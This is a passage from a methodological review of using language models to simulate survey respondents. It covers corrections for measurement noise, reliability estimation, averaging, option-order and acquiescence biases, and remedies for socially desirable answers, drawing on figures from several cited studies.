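Park and colleagues applied the correction to their simulations of 1,052 Americans. On 78 survey items with ordered answers, simulations that Claude Opus 5.5 based on interviews correlated with people's real answers at 0.57 on average. (These are polychoric correlations, which estimate how closely the continuous leanings behind the ordered answers are related.) People's answers two weeks apart correlated at 0.76, and two runs of the simulations at 0.99. The corrected correlation is

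0.57 / √(0.76 × 0.99) = 0.66

Almost all of the increase comes from people's noise. Correcting for that alone would give 0.65.

When Park and colleagues gave the simulations survey answers as well as interviews, the correlation was 0.64 before correction and 0.74 after it. The corrected figure should be compared with 1, not with people's retest correlation of 0.76, because a simulation that predicted everyone's true score exactly would have a corrected correlation of 1. Its uncorrected correlation would be √0.76, or 0.87. A corrected correlation of 0.74 means that the simulations account for about 55% of the variance in people's true scores.

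Random error does not explain every failure. In the economic games, the interview simulations' choices correlated with people's at only 0.11. People's own choices had a retest correlation of 0.44, but correcting for that unreliability raised the simulations' correlation only to 0.19.

The correction removes most of the difference between GPT-4o and the newer Opus 5.5. On the ordered items, GPT-4o's uncorrected correlation was 0.51, clearly below Opus 5.5's. After correction it was 0.65, almost the same as Opus 5.5's 0.66. On yes/no items, GPT-4o started behind, at 0.60 against 0.65, and ended slightly ahead, at 0.71 against 0.70. Park and colleagues conclude that the two models are indistinguishable on the General Social Survey once both are corrected. GPT-4o gains more because lower reliability leads to a larger correction, and its figures imply a run-to-run reliability of only about 0.8.

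Correcting for both sources of noise raises a more erratic model's score by more, because the formula estimates how well the model's average answer over many runs would match the person's average answer over many askings. A researcher who runs each simulation once will have the model's noise in the results, and should correct only for people's. Corrected that way, Opus 5.5 scores 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.59. Correcting for both makes sense if the researcher wants to know how much a model has inferred about each person, or can average many runs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of five GPT-4o runs should have a reliability of about 0.95. It should then correlate with people's answers at about 0.55, close to the 0.57 from a single run of Opus 5.5.

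The choice also affects other comparisons. Simulated people's opinions on different issues tend to correlate too strongly. For Opus 5.5, the correlations between items were 2.01 times as strong as people's, but only 1.43 times after Park and colleagues corrected both the model's and people's answers for noise. Much of the apparent exaggeration arose because noise had weakened the correlations in people's answers. For GPT-4o, the ratio rose slightly, from 2.27 to 2.40, because noise in the model's own answers had hidden some of its exaggeration.

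### When the correction returns impossible values

Spearman's formula needs the true reliabilities, but researchers only have estimates. Using an estimate causes little trouble when it is 0.76 and comes from a thousand people, but can produce an impossible result when it is close to zero. Suppose two measures correlate at 0.20 and have estimated reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.0004. Dividing 0.20 by the square root of the reliabilities' product, 0.014, gives a "corrected" correlation of 14, although no correlation can exceed 1.

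Li and Ni found many such values in their work on image classifiers. They correlated their two difficulty scores within each of 100 image categories, using about 500 images per category and averaging each score over two training runs. Some of the estimated reliabilities were near zero, and one was −0.06. Spearman's formula gave a correlation above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 categories, and the largest was about 24,000.

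A reliability estimate can be negative because of how the intraclass correlation works:

estimated reliability = 1 − W/B

W is the variation between repeated measurements of the same picture. B is the variation between the pictures' averages, scaled so that it would equal W on average if the scores were pure noise. When there is little real difference between pictures, chance can easily make W larger than B.

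Li and Ni proved that the correction's mean squared error is infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate runs, and even counting only samples where both estimated reliabilities are positive. Mean squared error is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth, averaged over the samples a researcher might have drawn. Estimated reliabilities between 0.005 and 0.01 are about half as likely as those between 0.01 and 0.02, but they make the squared correction twice as large, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. The range from 0.0025 to 0.005 adds about that amount too, as does each successive halving, so the total is infinite.

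The proof holds for samples of any size, but the chance of an estimate near zero falls very quickly as the sample grows. In practice, the problem arises with small samples and unreliable measures. Trimming impossible values to 1 or −1 makes the error finite but not small. Li and Ni simulated 50 units (the people or things being measured) with three measurements each, reliabilities of 0.2 and a true correlation of 0.4. The trimmed correction had a mean squared error of 0.52, compared with 0.12 for no correction.

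They propose a rule that corrects only when the data can support it:

1. Estimate the reliability of each measure from repeated measurements. If possible, calculate the observed correlation from different ones.
2. Test whether each reliability is distinguishable from zero, using a test that pure noise would pass one time in ten. If either measure fails, report the uncorrected correlation and say that the correction was declined.
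3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, which the true value should exceed only one time in ten.
4. Check whether the noise depends on the score, for example because high-scoring units vary more between repeats. If the dependence is strong, calculate another bound by resampling the units 400 times, and keep the larger of the two.
5. If the observed correlation uses averages of a different number of repeats, adjust the bounds to match with the Spearman–Brown formula.
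6. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the bounds, and cut anything beyond 1 or −1 back to that limit.

With 50 units and three measurements of each, an estimated reliability below about 0.26 fails the test. If both reliability estimates are 0.50, both pass, and their upper bounds are about 0.64. The rule then corrects an observed correlation of 0.30 to 0.47, whereas Spearman's formula would give 0.60. At this sample size, the rule cannot multiply a correlation by more than 2.12.

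The rule usually makes no correction when a dataset is small and noisy, as happened 84–94% of the time in simulations with reliabilities of 0.2 and at most 50 units. Its mean squared error was never more than 0.01 above that of the uncorrected correlation. With 500 units, it cut the error by more than half, from 0.105 to 0.048. It did less well when reliability was low and the true correlation was as high as 0.8, where its error was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for one alternative.

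Declining to correct avoids a worse estimate, but the uncorrected estimate is still poor. The mean squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35, in a simulation where the true correlation was only 0.40. "Declined" therefore means that the data provide little information about the true correlation, and the low uncorrected figure is not evidence that the two things are unrelated.

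Li and Ni tested this rule on image classifiers and simulated data, not on questionnaires. The rule can't return an impossible value whatever the distribution of scores, but its confidence bounds assume a normal distribution, which yes/no answers don't have. Park and colleagues' corrections are in no danger of producing extremely large values, because even their least reliable game had a retest correlation of 0.31 in a sample of about 1,000, roughly ten standard errors above zero. The rule would matter far more in studies that treat each model as one respondent, such as the comparison of 12 models' sexism scores with the reference letters they wrote.

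Spearman's correction can be applied to language models, but both reliabilities must be clearly above zero and the two measures should come from separate runs. The researcher also has to decide whether the model's own noise should count against it.

### How much of a person's answers is predictable

Some of the variation in people's answers is noise, so no model can predict all of it. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) uses a retest to estimate how much is predictable. The 2,058 people in its data answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The analysis covered 49 items, but each person saw only 37 because some items belonged to experiments with several versions.

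Ahn and colleagues first subtracted each item's average from everyone's answers, leaving each person's deviation from the average. Without this step, a model could score well by knowing which items people generally give higher answers to, even if it knew nothing about the individual. The deviations correlated at 0.612 across the two occasions. Under classical test theory, that correlation is the stable share of the variance, and the remaining 38.8% is noise that no model can predict.

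GPT-4.1-mini, which received a long record of each person's earlier survey answers, explained 5.28% of the variance in these deviations, or about 9% of the predictable part. The 9% figure comes from Spearman's correction in squared form, applied only to people's noise. It shows that people's inconsistency cannot be the main reason the model did badly.

The same model looks much better on an ordinary accuracy score. It scored 72.7 out of 100, while people's own earlier answers scored 81.6, so the model appears to reach 89% of the human level. But predicting the average answer for everybody scored 75.6, higher than the model.

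Of the 61.2 percentage points of stable signal, 54.8 came from people's distinctive reactions to specific items, and only 6.4 came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people. The model recovered about a tenth of the item-specific signal. It recovered roughly a quarter on ten items about support for policies, but less than 1% on 29 items outside that set. The records also contained more information than the model used. Using the same records, a simple statistical model explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations, although it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the same items.

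Park and colleagues' interview simulations seem far more successful, since a corrected correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 43% of the stable differences between people. The simulations used a newer model and a different kind of correlation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Their source material was also more relevant to the questions, since the interviews contained the answer to about one item in ten and some basis for inferring it for another four in ten.

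The 0.612 estimate counts whatever lasted four weeks as stable, including people's memory of their earlier answers, and counts any real change of mind as noise. Neither problem threatens the main conclusion. If memory had inflated the figure and only 40% of the variance were stable, the model would still have explained just 13% of the predictable part. Ahn and colleagues also applied the same 61.2% to 133 items from 18 other studies, which people had answered only once. This step is less secure because reliability varies so much between items that the true share for those items could be quite different.

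This method of estimating how much of people's answers is predictable applies fully to language models, because it corrects only for noise in those answers and so doesn't depend on how the model works. But the model's predictions must be unrelated to that noise. They may not be if the model's information comes from the same survey round as the answers it has to predict, since a respondent's passing mood could affect both.

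### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging several independent answers divides the variance of the noise by the number of answers. The least consistent model in Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, DeepSeek 3.2, had an intraclass correlation of 0.52 for a single run, and averaging five runs should raise it to about 0.84. Averaging would raise the correlation very little for a model such as Opus 5.5, which is already at 0.99. The benefit also depends on the task. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that most models vary little between runs on questions with a right or wrong answer, but scores for open-ended work such as essays and code can vary more.

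This remedy suits models better than people, who would remember their earlier answers and lose patience.

Averaging can't remove a bias that every run shares. Suppose a model's answers are too high by 0.16 on average and also vary randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.50. Its typical error is 0.52 with one run, 0.22 when ten runs are averaged and 0.17 with a hundred, and no number of runs will bring it below 0.16.

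A bias of that size is realistic. Park and colleagues compared people's average answer to each survey item with the average from simulations based on interviews and surveys. The typical gap was 0.16 standard deviations, while people's own averages moved by only 0.03 between rounds. In a game about trusting a stranger with money, people sent 68% of what they had and the simulations sent 52%. The same model sent 50% when it received no information about the person, so the simulations had probably stayed close to its default. More runs would make the simulations' average more precise but would not bring it closer to people's.

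Averaging can also distort the results of a simulated survey. If every simulated person has a 70% chance of saying yes, running each one once will produce about 70% yes answers. But if the researcher runs each person many times and keeps the majority answer, the result is 100% yes. Averaging works for finding a model's usual answer or predicting an individual's, but not for reproducing a survey in which each person answers once.

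Random error also affects comparisons of how much people's and simulations' answers vary. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that noisy scores vary more than the true scores behind them, and that researchers can correct for this by subtracting the average error variance. With a reliability of 0.76, people's true scores would have a standard deviation about 87% as large as that of their observed answers. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of the simulations' answers was 84% of people's with interviews alone and 87% with surveys added. By this rough calculation, these simulations vary about as much as people's true opinions do, and the gap between their spread and that of people's observed answers is mostly due to random error. Simulations based only on demographic facts had a standard deviation 70% of people's, which is too low even after the correction.

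As a cure for sampling noise, averaging carries over fully. As a cure for bias it fails, just as it does with people.

### Three-wave models

Heise's formula uses three interviews to separate noise from real change. An unchanged model in fresh sessions has no real change. If its reliability is 0.90, all three correlations between runs will be about 0.90, and the formula returns 0.90 × 0.90 / 0.90, or 0.90, which is the same estimate that two runs would have given.

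The third run can even be misleading, because chance differences between the three correlations will look like change. This also happens in surveys of people. Among the items that Park and colleagues matched to Hout and Hastings's long panels, published stability estimates went as high as 1.04, though the maximum possible is 1.

A provider's update can change a model's true scores, so Heise's method may have real change to measure if updates occur between waves. But updates also make the method's assumptions doubtful, including the assumption that reliability stays constant. Suppose an update between the first two waves raises a model's reliability from 0.80 to 0.99 without changing its true scores. The method will estimate stability over that interval at about 0.90 instead of 1, wrongly indicating that the true scores changed.

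The method also assumes that the first wave affects the third only through the second. Providers can violate this assumption by withdrawing an update and restoring the old version. Suppose reliability is 0.90 throughout and the two versions' true scores correlate at 0.80. Neighbouring waves will correlate at 0.72, but the first and third will correlate at 0.90 because both come from the old version. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.58 and an impossible stability of 1.25.

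Researchers can avoid these problems by running the model several times on each date. Differences between runs on the same date measure noise, and any additional difference between dates comes from a change in the model. If runs from the same date correlate at 0.90 and runs from different dates at 0.72, stability is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. The method requires only two dates and works even if reliability changes, as long as the researcher estimates reliability separately for each date.

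Such checks also guard against unannounced updates, which Li and Ni point out can fall in the middle of a study. Park and colleagues checked GPT-4o for changes using 50 of their participants. The current version predicted 66% of the participants' answers, compared with 67% for the 2024 simulations. This suggests that overall accuracy was stable, but many individual answers could have changed in both directions without affecting it, as in Converse's panel. The prompts also differed, since those from 2024 included extra notes about each person. Comparing the old and new answers one by one would be a better test.

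Three-wave models therefore fail for a fixed language model. They can be applied, under some conditions, to a language model that has been updated, but they are worth using only when someone recorded a single run on each date and can't collect more, perhaps because the provider has retired the model.

The long panels are still useful for the human side of the comparison because they provide a reliability estimate meant to exclude real changes of opinion. The choice of estimate affects the correction. Suppose a simulation with no noise of its own correlated at 0.40 with people's answers about gender and family. Spearman's formula would raise that to 0.46 using the two-week correlation of 0.75, or to 0.53 using the long panels' reliability of 0.57.

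## Correcting for wording, order and response style

Averaging more runs can't remove a bias that affects every run in the same direction. Survey designers deal with this when they write the questionnaire, for example by varying the order of the options so that no answer always benefits from coming first. Their remedies rest on assumptions about how people answer. Some work better on language models than on people, but appeals to honesty have done little for models.

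### Rotating the answer options

If people tend to favour the first option, a survey can show each option first to an equal share of respondents. Suppose 80% of people prefer "yes" to "no", but one respondent in ten picks whatever comes first. "Yes" gets 82% when it comes first and 72% when it comes second, for an average of 77%. Rotating the options removes this advantage, but the careless answers still pull the result towards an even split. The effect is small if few people answer this way.

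Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tried this remedy on 43 models, from early ones with 110 million parameters to GPT-3 and GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on subjects such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. They prompted each model with only a question and its lettered options, recorded the probability it assigned to each letter, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

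They first measured each model's preference for the letter A, which is its average probability of choosing A across all orders of the options minus the probability expected without bias. On a yes/no question, a model that always chooses A scores 0.5 and an unbiased model scores 0. Every model had a substantial bias. Those with a few billion parameters or fewer tended to give the same letter whatever the question. Instruction tuning made little difference. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter A to other positions, so the label mattered as well as the order.

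Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the choices. (They used at most 5,000 orders for the longest questions, and 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost.) They measured how evenly the answers were spread on a scale from 0, where a model always gives the same answer, to 1, where every answer is equally likely. People's scores vary greatly from question to question, since people divide almost evenly between male and female but mostly answer no when asked if they gave birth in the past year. After the adjustment, base models of every size scored about 1 on every question. Most of the apparent differences between these models came from their preference for certain labels.

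Instruction-tuned models kept more variation between questions, so some of their answers depended on the content. Instruction tuning did not consistently bring answers closer to the census, though it seemed to help models with more than 70 billion parameters. Every model's answers were closer to an even split than to those of the population of the United States or of any state. GPT-4 resembled people most, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

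The researchers found a related problem in opinion polls, where models seemed to agree most with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Earlier research had concluded that base models best represented Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. On those polls, these were the income, political and religious groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

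The census questions are a harsh test because a model without a persona has no sex or income to report. An even split is a reasonable answer for the sex of an unspecified person, but not for whether that person gave birth last year.

Averaging over the two option orders can also produce a nearly even split when the model does have a preference. Suppose a model would choose "yes" 80% of the time based on content alone, which is odds of 4 to 1, and the label A multiplies the odds of whichever answer it is attached to by 99. The model then chooses "yes" almost 100% of the time when it is option A and 4% of the time when it is option B, for an average of 52%. This could explain part of the result for the small models with the strongest biases.

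Researchers who can read a model's probabilities have a better correction. In the example, the odds of "yes" are 396 to 1 in one order and 4 to 99 in the other. Multiplying the two and taking the square root gives 4 to 1, the original preference. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes PriDe, which estimates a model's preference for each label from a small number of reordered questions and then removes it from the rest. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies the same idea to the wording of answer scales. It measures the probability a model gives to phrases such as "very important" when no question comes before them, and adjusts the answers to match. This correction has no equivalent for people, who can't respond to an answer scale without a question.

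### Option order in recent models

When the order of the options changes, the best recent models usually keep their answers, whereas earlier models answered almost at random. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked several models for a verdict on each item 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. In 82.7% of model-item pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Listing an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

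Some results were far from the average. In later questions, GPT-5 mini favoured the first option by up to 15.8 points when it restated its verdict in an open format, and the last option by up to 23.3 points when it had to answer yes or no. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also shuffled the options in scenarios about nuclear weapons. Over 6,704 runs of one type of scenario, a GPT model's choices split 38% to 62% between the two positions, but in another type they split almost exactly evenly. A researcher therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and apply the result to every questionnaire.

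Option order has the least influence when a model strongly favors one answer. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options of a law school admission test changed 0.5–6.2% of the strongest models' answers and 25–30% of small models' answers. *Bits or permutations?* cites a study that tested four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Opinion questions have no correct answer for a model to favor, so good results on exams are weak evidence that order won't affect the opinions it gives.

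Small models are still sensitive to the order of answer options. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, by roughly a fifth of the scale. The researchers dealt with this by reversing the scale for half of the simulated answers.

Rotating the answer options therefore also works for models. A survey normally shows each person only one order, so rotation corrects the totals but not the individual answers. A model can answer the same question in every order, so its individual answers can be corrected too. Five options can be arranged in 120 orders, but five orders are enough to put every option in every position once.

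Changing the order of the questions gives more mixed results. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) had a Gemini model fill in a media survey as simulated Koreans. With the questions in a fixed order, 33.4% of the simulated respondents said they used short-form video. Randomizing the order raised this to 60.1%, closer to the 69.8% of real respondents, but reduced the average error over all the indicators only from 16.8 to 14.8 points.

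Asking each question in a fresh session would prevent earlier questions from affecting later answers, but it could change the answers in other ways. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split their questionnaire into 12 separate requests, one model's scale scores moved by as much as 1.26 standard deviations. They regard this as a loss of consistency within each simulated person. Since the answers had been too consistent before the split, some loss might be an improvement, but they did not test this.

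### Balancing agree and disagree items

Survey designers correct for a tendency to agree with every statement by writing half of the items in the opposite direction. Suppose someone's real talkativeness is 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the tendency to agree adds half a point to each answer. They give 4.5 to "I am talkative" and 2.5 to "I am quiet". Reversing the second answer gives 3.5, so the average is 4. The correction relies on the tendency being equally strong for both kinds of item and on respondents understanding the reversed wording.

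Balancing works whichever way the bias goes. That is useful because *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A correction borrowed from research on people, who usually lean towards agreement, would increase the bias in models that favour "no".

The 37 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested tended to agree only slightly more than real employees, by 0.24 standard deviations on average. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 0.54 standard deviations less than the employees, while Nova 2 Lite agreed 1.26 more. The models' answers also seem to reflect the reversed wording of items at least in part, since in all 31 models with repeated runs, simulated employees who agreed more with direct items tended to agree less with reversed ones.

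The correction may fail even when a model partly recognizes reversed items. *Probable but Not Valid* found that every model it tested distinguished less sharply than people between direct and reversed items. At the extreme, a model that gives 4 to every statement averages 3 after the correction, which looks like a moderate opinion although the model has ignored what the statements mean. Reporting scores for direct and reversed items separately would reveal this.

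Balancing also doesn't correct for models' tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, the response style that most distinguishes them from people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the share of answers at the ends was 22 percentage points lower for models than for people, and the share in the middle was 17 points higher. Suppose a person would give 5 to a direct item and 1 to a reversed one, and the simulation gives 4 and 2. The balanced score is then 4 instead of 5, because both answers are too moderate and the errors don't cancel.

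### Offering "don't know"

Survey designers offer "don't know" because people without an opinion may otherwise invent one. They assume that these people will choose "don't know" and that people with real opinions mostly won't. A model may choose it for a different reason, since training can teach the model to decline sensitive questions whether or not its answers to them would be stable.

The evidence on models is thin. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports the most relevant test, which used questions about social groups that include an "unknown" option. The model chose "unknown" 92.6% of the time when that option came first and about 95% of the time when it was in either of the other two positions. Using only one order would have misstated the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but on 7.8% of the questions, the option's position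 alone determined whether the model answered or chose "unknown". Researchers therefore need to rotate this option too, especially if they plan to drop the questions on which the model chooses it.

Simulated people also rarely skip questions. In *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), 9,000 requests produced no refusals and only five skipped answers. On ten items from a large American election survey, up to 13.7% of real respondents gave no usable opinion. A comparison that excludes those respondents misses this difference.

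Researchers could test whether a "don't know" option identifies questions on which models have no opinion by asking each question many times without the option and then many times with it. If it does, models should choose "don't know" mainly on questions where their answers had varied. If they choose it just as often on questions where they had always given the same answer, the choice probably reflects caution.

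Counting refusals is a poor substitute for this test. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* kept refusals in its analysis because people also decline to answer, but it counted replies that didn't fit the question as refusals too. Llama 8B's total fell from 41 to 10 out of 3,160 when the model was allowed to reason before answering, so at least some of the 41 were probably failures to follow the format.

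### When different wordings can be averaged

Asking a question in several ways and averaging the answers makes the result depend less on any one wording. This assumes that a researcher would have been equally happy to use any of the versions.

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends the classical model by separating error by source, such as the wording, the order of the options or the occasion. Each source is called a facet. A facet is random if the versions used are a sample from many that would have served equally well, and the researcher wants a conclusion that covers them all. It is fixed if the researcher is interested in those particular versions. Averaging reduces noise when the facet is random, but can mix the answers to different questions when it is fixed.

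For a random facet such as wording, the reliability of the average of *n* versions is

g(*n*) = variance between items / (variance between items + variance from wording ÷ *n*)

The wording variance here covers only effects that differ from item to item. If one wording makes every item easier by the same amount, the overall score changes but the items stay in the same order. Li and Ni used this approach to test how well one version of a prompt measures the difficulty of test questions. The reliability of a single version was at most 0.65 for each of their 15 models. Averaging four versions would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.88.

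Researchers use a simple rule to decide which facets of a test to average over. If the reported result names a facet, as in "accuracy with two examples", that facet is fixed and each version needs its own result. If the result doesn't name it and the versions are interchangeable, the facet is random and results are averaged across versions. Researchers should decide this before they see the data, and treat doubtful cases as fixed.

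Li and Ni's main example uses 2,365 questions from the ARC-Easy science benchmark. Each model answered every question in four wordings and four option orders, first with no solved examples in the prompt and then with two. Without examples, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 percentage points. With two examples, it lost by 16.6. Averaging the two settings puts Qwen ahead by 6.4 points and hides this reversal. Across four benchmarks, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals among 270 comparisons, and averaging the settings produced an overall winner in 15 of those 16 cases.

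The reversal in the example depended on formatting. Llama's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.68 when the two solved examples appeared in the same message as the question. When they appeared as earlier turns of a conversation, its accuracy returned to about 0.89, at least with the options in their original order. Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved this model, so they may be much less common in other models. The case still supports reporting results for each setting separately, because the problem was not visible in the average.

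Keeping settings apart makes it harder to identify the better model. In simulated benchmarks where the same model was better in both settings, Li and Ni's method identified it 89.5% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the average. Averaging over wordings and option orders, however, seems to have been safe. When Li and Ni wrote four new wordings, only 1 of the 93 rankings they had established on ARC-Easy reversed.

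Researchers need to test separately whether different wordings of an opinion question are interchangeable. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared models on factual tests and on questions about values and politics. The effects of different kinds of prompt change varied between the two types of question, so a change that is harmless in a factual test may still affect answers to an opinion question.

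Averaging answers across wordings is reasonable when the wordings produce only small, unsystematic differences. *The Generation Gap* (2024) used eight prompts for each of 249 World Values Survey questions and got inconsistent answers to 56.3% of them. But on 95.5% of the questions, more than half of the answers fell on one option or its neighbours, so an average was usually a fair summary.

Averaging across wordings is much riskier when the conclusion depends on the wording. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* averaged results from three framings of its question. For simulated people in France, one model's age gap was 0.50 in one framing and −0.82 in another, so which age group came out lonelier depended on the framing. An average of those figures would describe neither result. Similarly, averaging the "forbid" and "not allow" results in the old experiment on free speech would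 not show how people answered either question.

### Reducing socially desirable answers

People sometimes hide opinions that might make them look bad. Interviewers therefore promise not to judge them, use neutral wording, or ask what other people think. These remedies assume the respondent has an honest answer and would give it under less pressure. Training that discourages offensive statements can have a similar effect on a model's answers, even though the model has no reputation to protect.

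Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested such remedies on three models. They simulated 5,441 Americans, using the characteristics of people in a 2020 election survey, and compared their answers with the real ones on subjects such as refugees, gun laws and gay marriage. For each item, they identified the most socially approved answer and measured how far the simulated public was from the real one in its support for that answer, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. The first row of the table shows the average gap with the original questions, and the others show how much each remedy changed it:

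| Change to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Neutral wording in the third person | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question (six items only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical and objective | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Request for sincerity and promise of no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

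Neutral, third-person wording worked best, but it closed only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap for two models and widened it for the third. With just nine items, most of the changes in the table could be due to the choice of questions. The promise of no judgment made GPT-4.1 mini worse, which was one of the clearer results. Reversing the questions worked badly, partly because it could change their meaning. One item asked about families in which the man works and the woman looks after the home, and its "reverse" asked about couples who share both roles.

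In a separate test, Chapala and colleagues changed only the point of view, asking what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think. This reliably narrowed the gap for Llama 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. The change probably works for a different reason than it does in people, who can reveal their own views by attributing them to others. The new wording asks a model to predict what someone would say instead of playing that person.

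The study can't fully separate social desirability bias from political bias, because the socially desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on every item with a clear direction. Some of the human respondents used as the benchmark probably also adjusted their answers to look better, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce what people say in surveys, not necessarily what they believe.

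Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results also suggest that instructions have limited effect. Their standard prompt already told models not to give socially desirable answers, yet the answers still varied too little. Adding an instruction to use the whole scale closed only part of the gap in spread. *GYROval* (2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that position bias also persists when the prompt explains that the options are in random order.

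Rotation and balancing change the questionnaire so that a bias cancels out whether or not the respondent cooperates, whereas an instruction works only if the model can follow it. Even then, a model told to vary its answers may vary them in ways unrelated to how real people differ.

### Sorting the errors

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to classify the ways a survey can go wrong. It separates errors of representation, such as interviewing the wrong people, from errors of measurement, such as asking a leading question. It also distinguishes bias from random variation. The American Association for Public Opinion Research applies the framework to AI in *Responsible AI Integration In Survey Research* (2026).

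*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes total simulated survey error, Sen and colleagues' version of total survey error for simulated respondents. It assigns errors to the stages of designing a simulation, which is useful because a wrong total can have many causes. If a simulated public is too liberal, the profiles may leave out conservatives, the model may favour option A, or the software may discard replies it can't read. Rotating the options would fix only the model's preference for option A. *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) similarly divides a simulation into layers to find out where it fails.

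In a case study of voting in the 2024 US election, Sen and colleagues found that adding attitudes such as party identification to the profiles had the strongest and most consistent effect. This suggests researchers should check the profiles before refining the wording. But party identification strongly predicts how someone votes, so the effect may be smaller for other questions.

The framework is harder to apply to errors that arise from the profile and the question together. Suchecki and Florès based 14,000 simulated people on real participants in the European Social Survey, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini answer 15 attitude questions as these people. The profiles accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. The models tended to rely on whichever detail in the profile was closest in meaning to the question. This produced stereotypes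 even though the profiles came from real people's answers and the questions from an established survey. More detailed profiles could make the stereotyping worse, and changing the order of the options would not correct it.

When a model answers as itself, the representation half of the framework has no clear meaning, because there is no population for the answers to represent. The measurement half still applies, but researchers have no independent record of the model's opinions to check the corrected answers against. They can show that an answer stays consistent under rotation, reversal and rewording, which rules out some errors but doesn't prove the answer is right.
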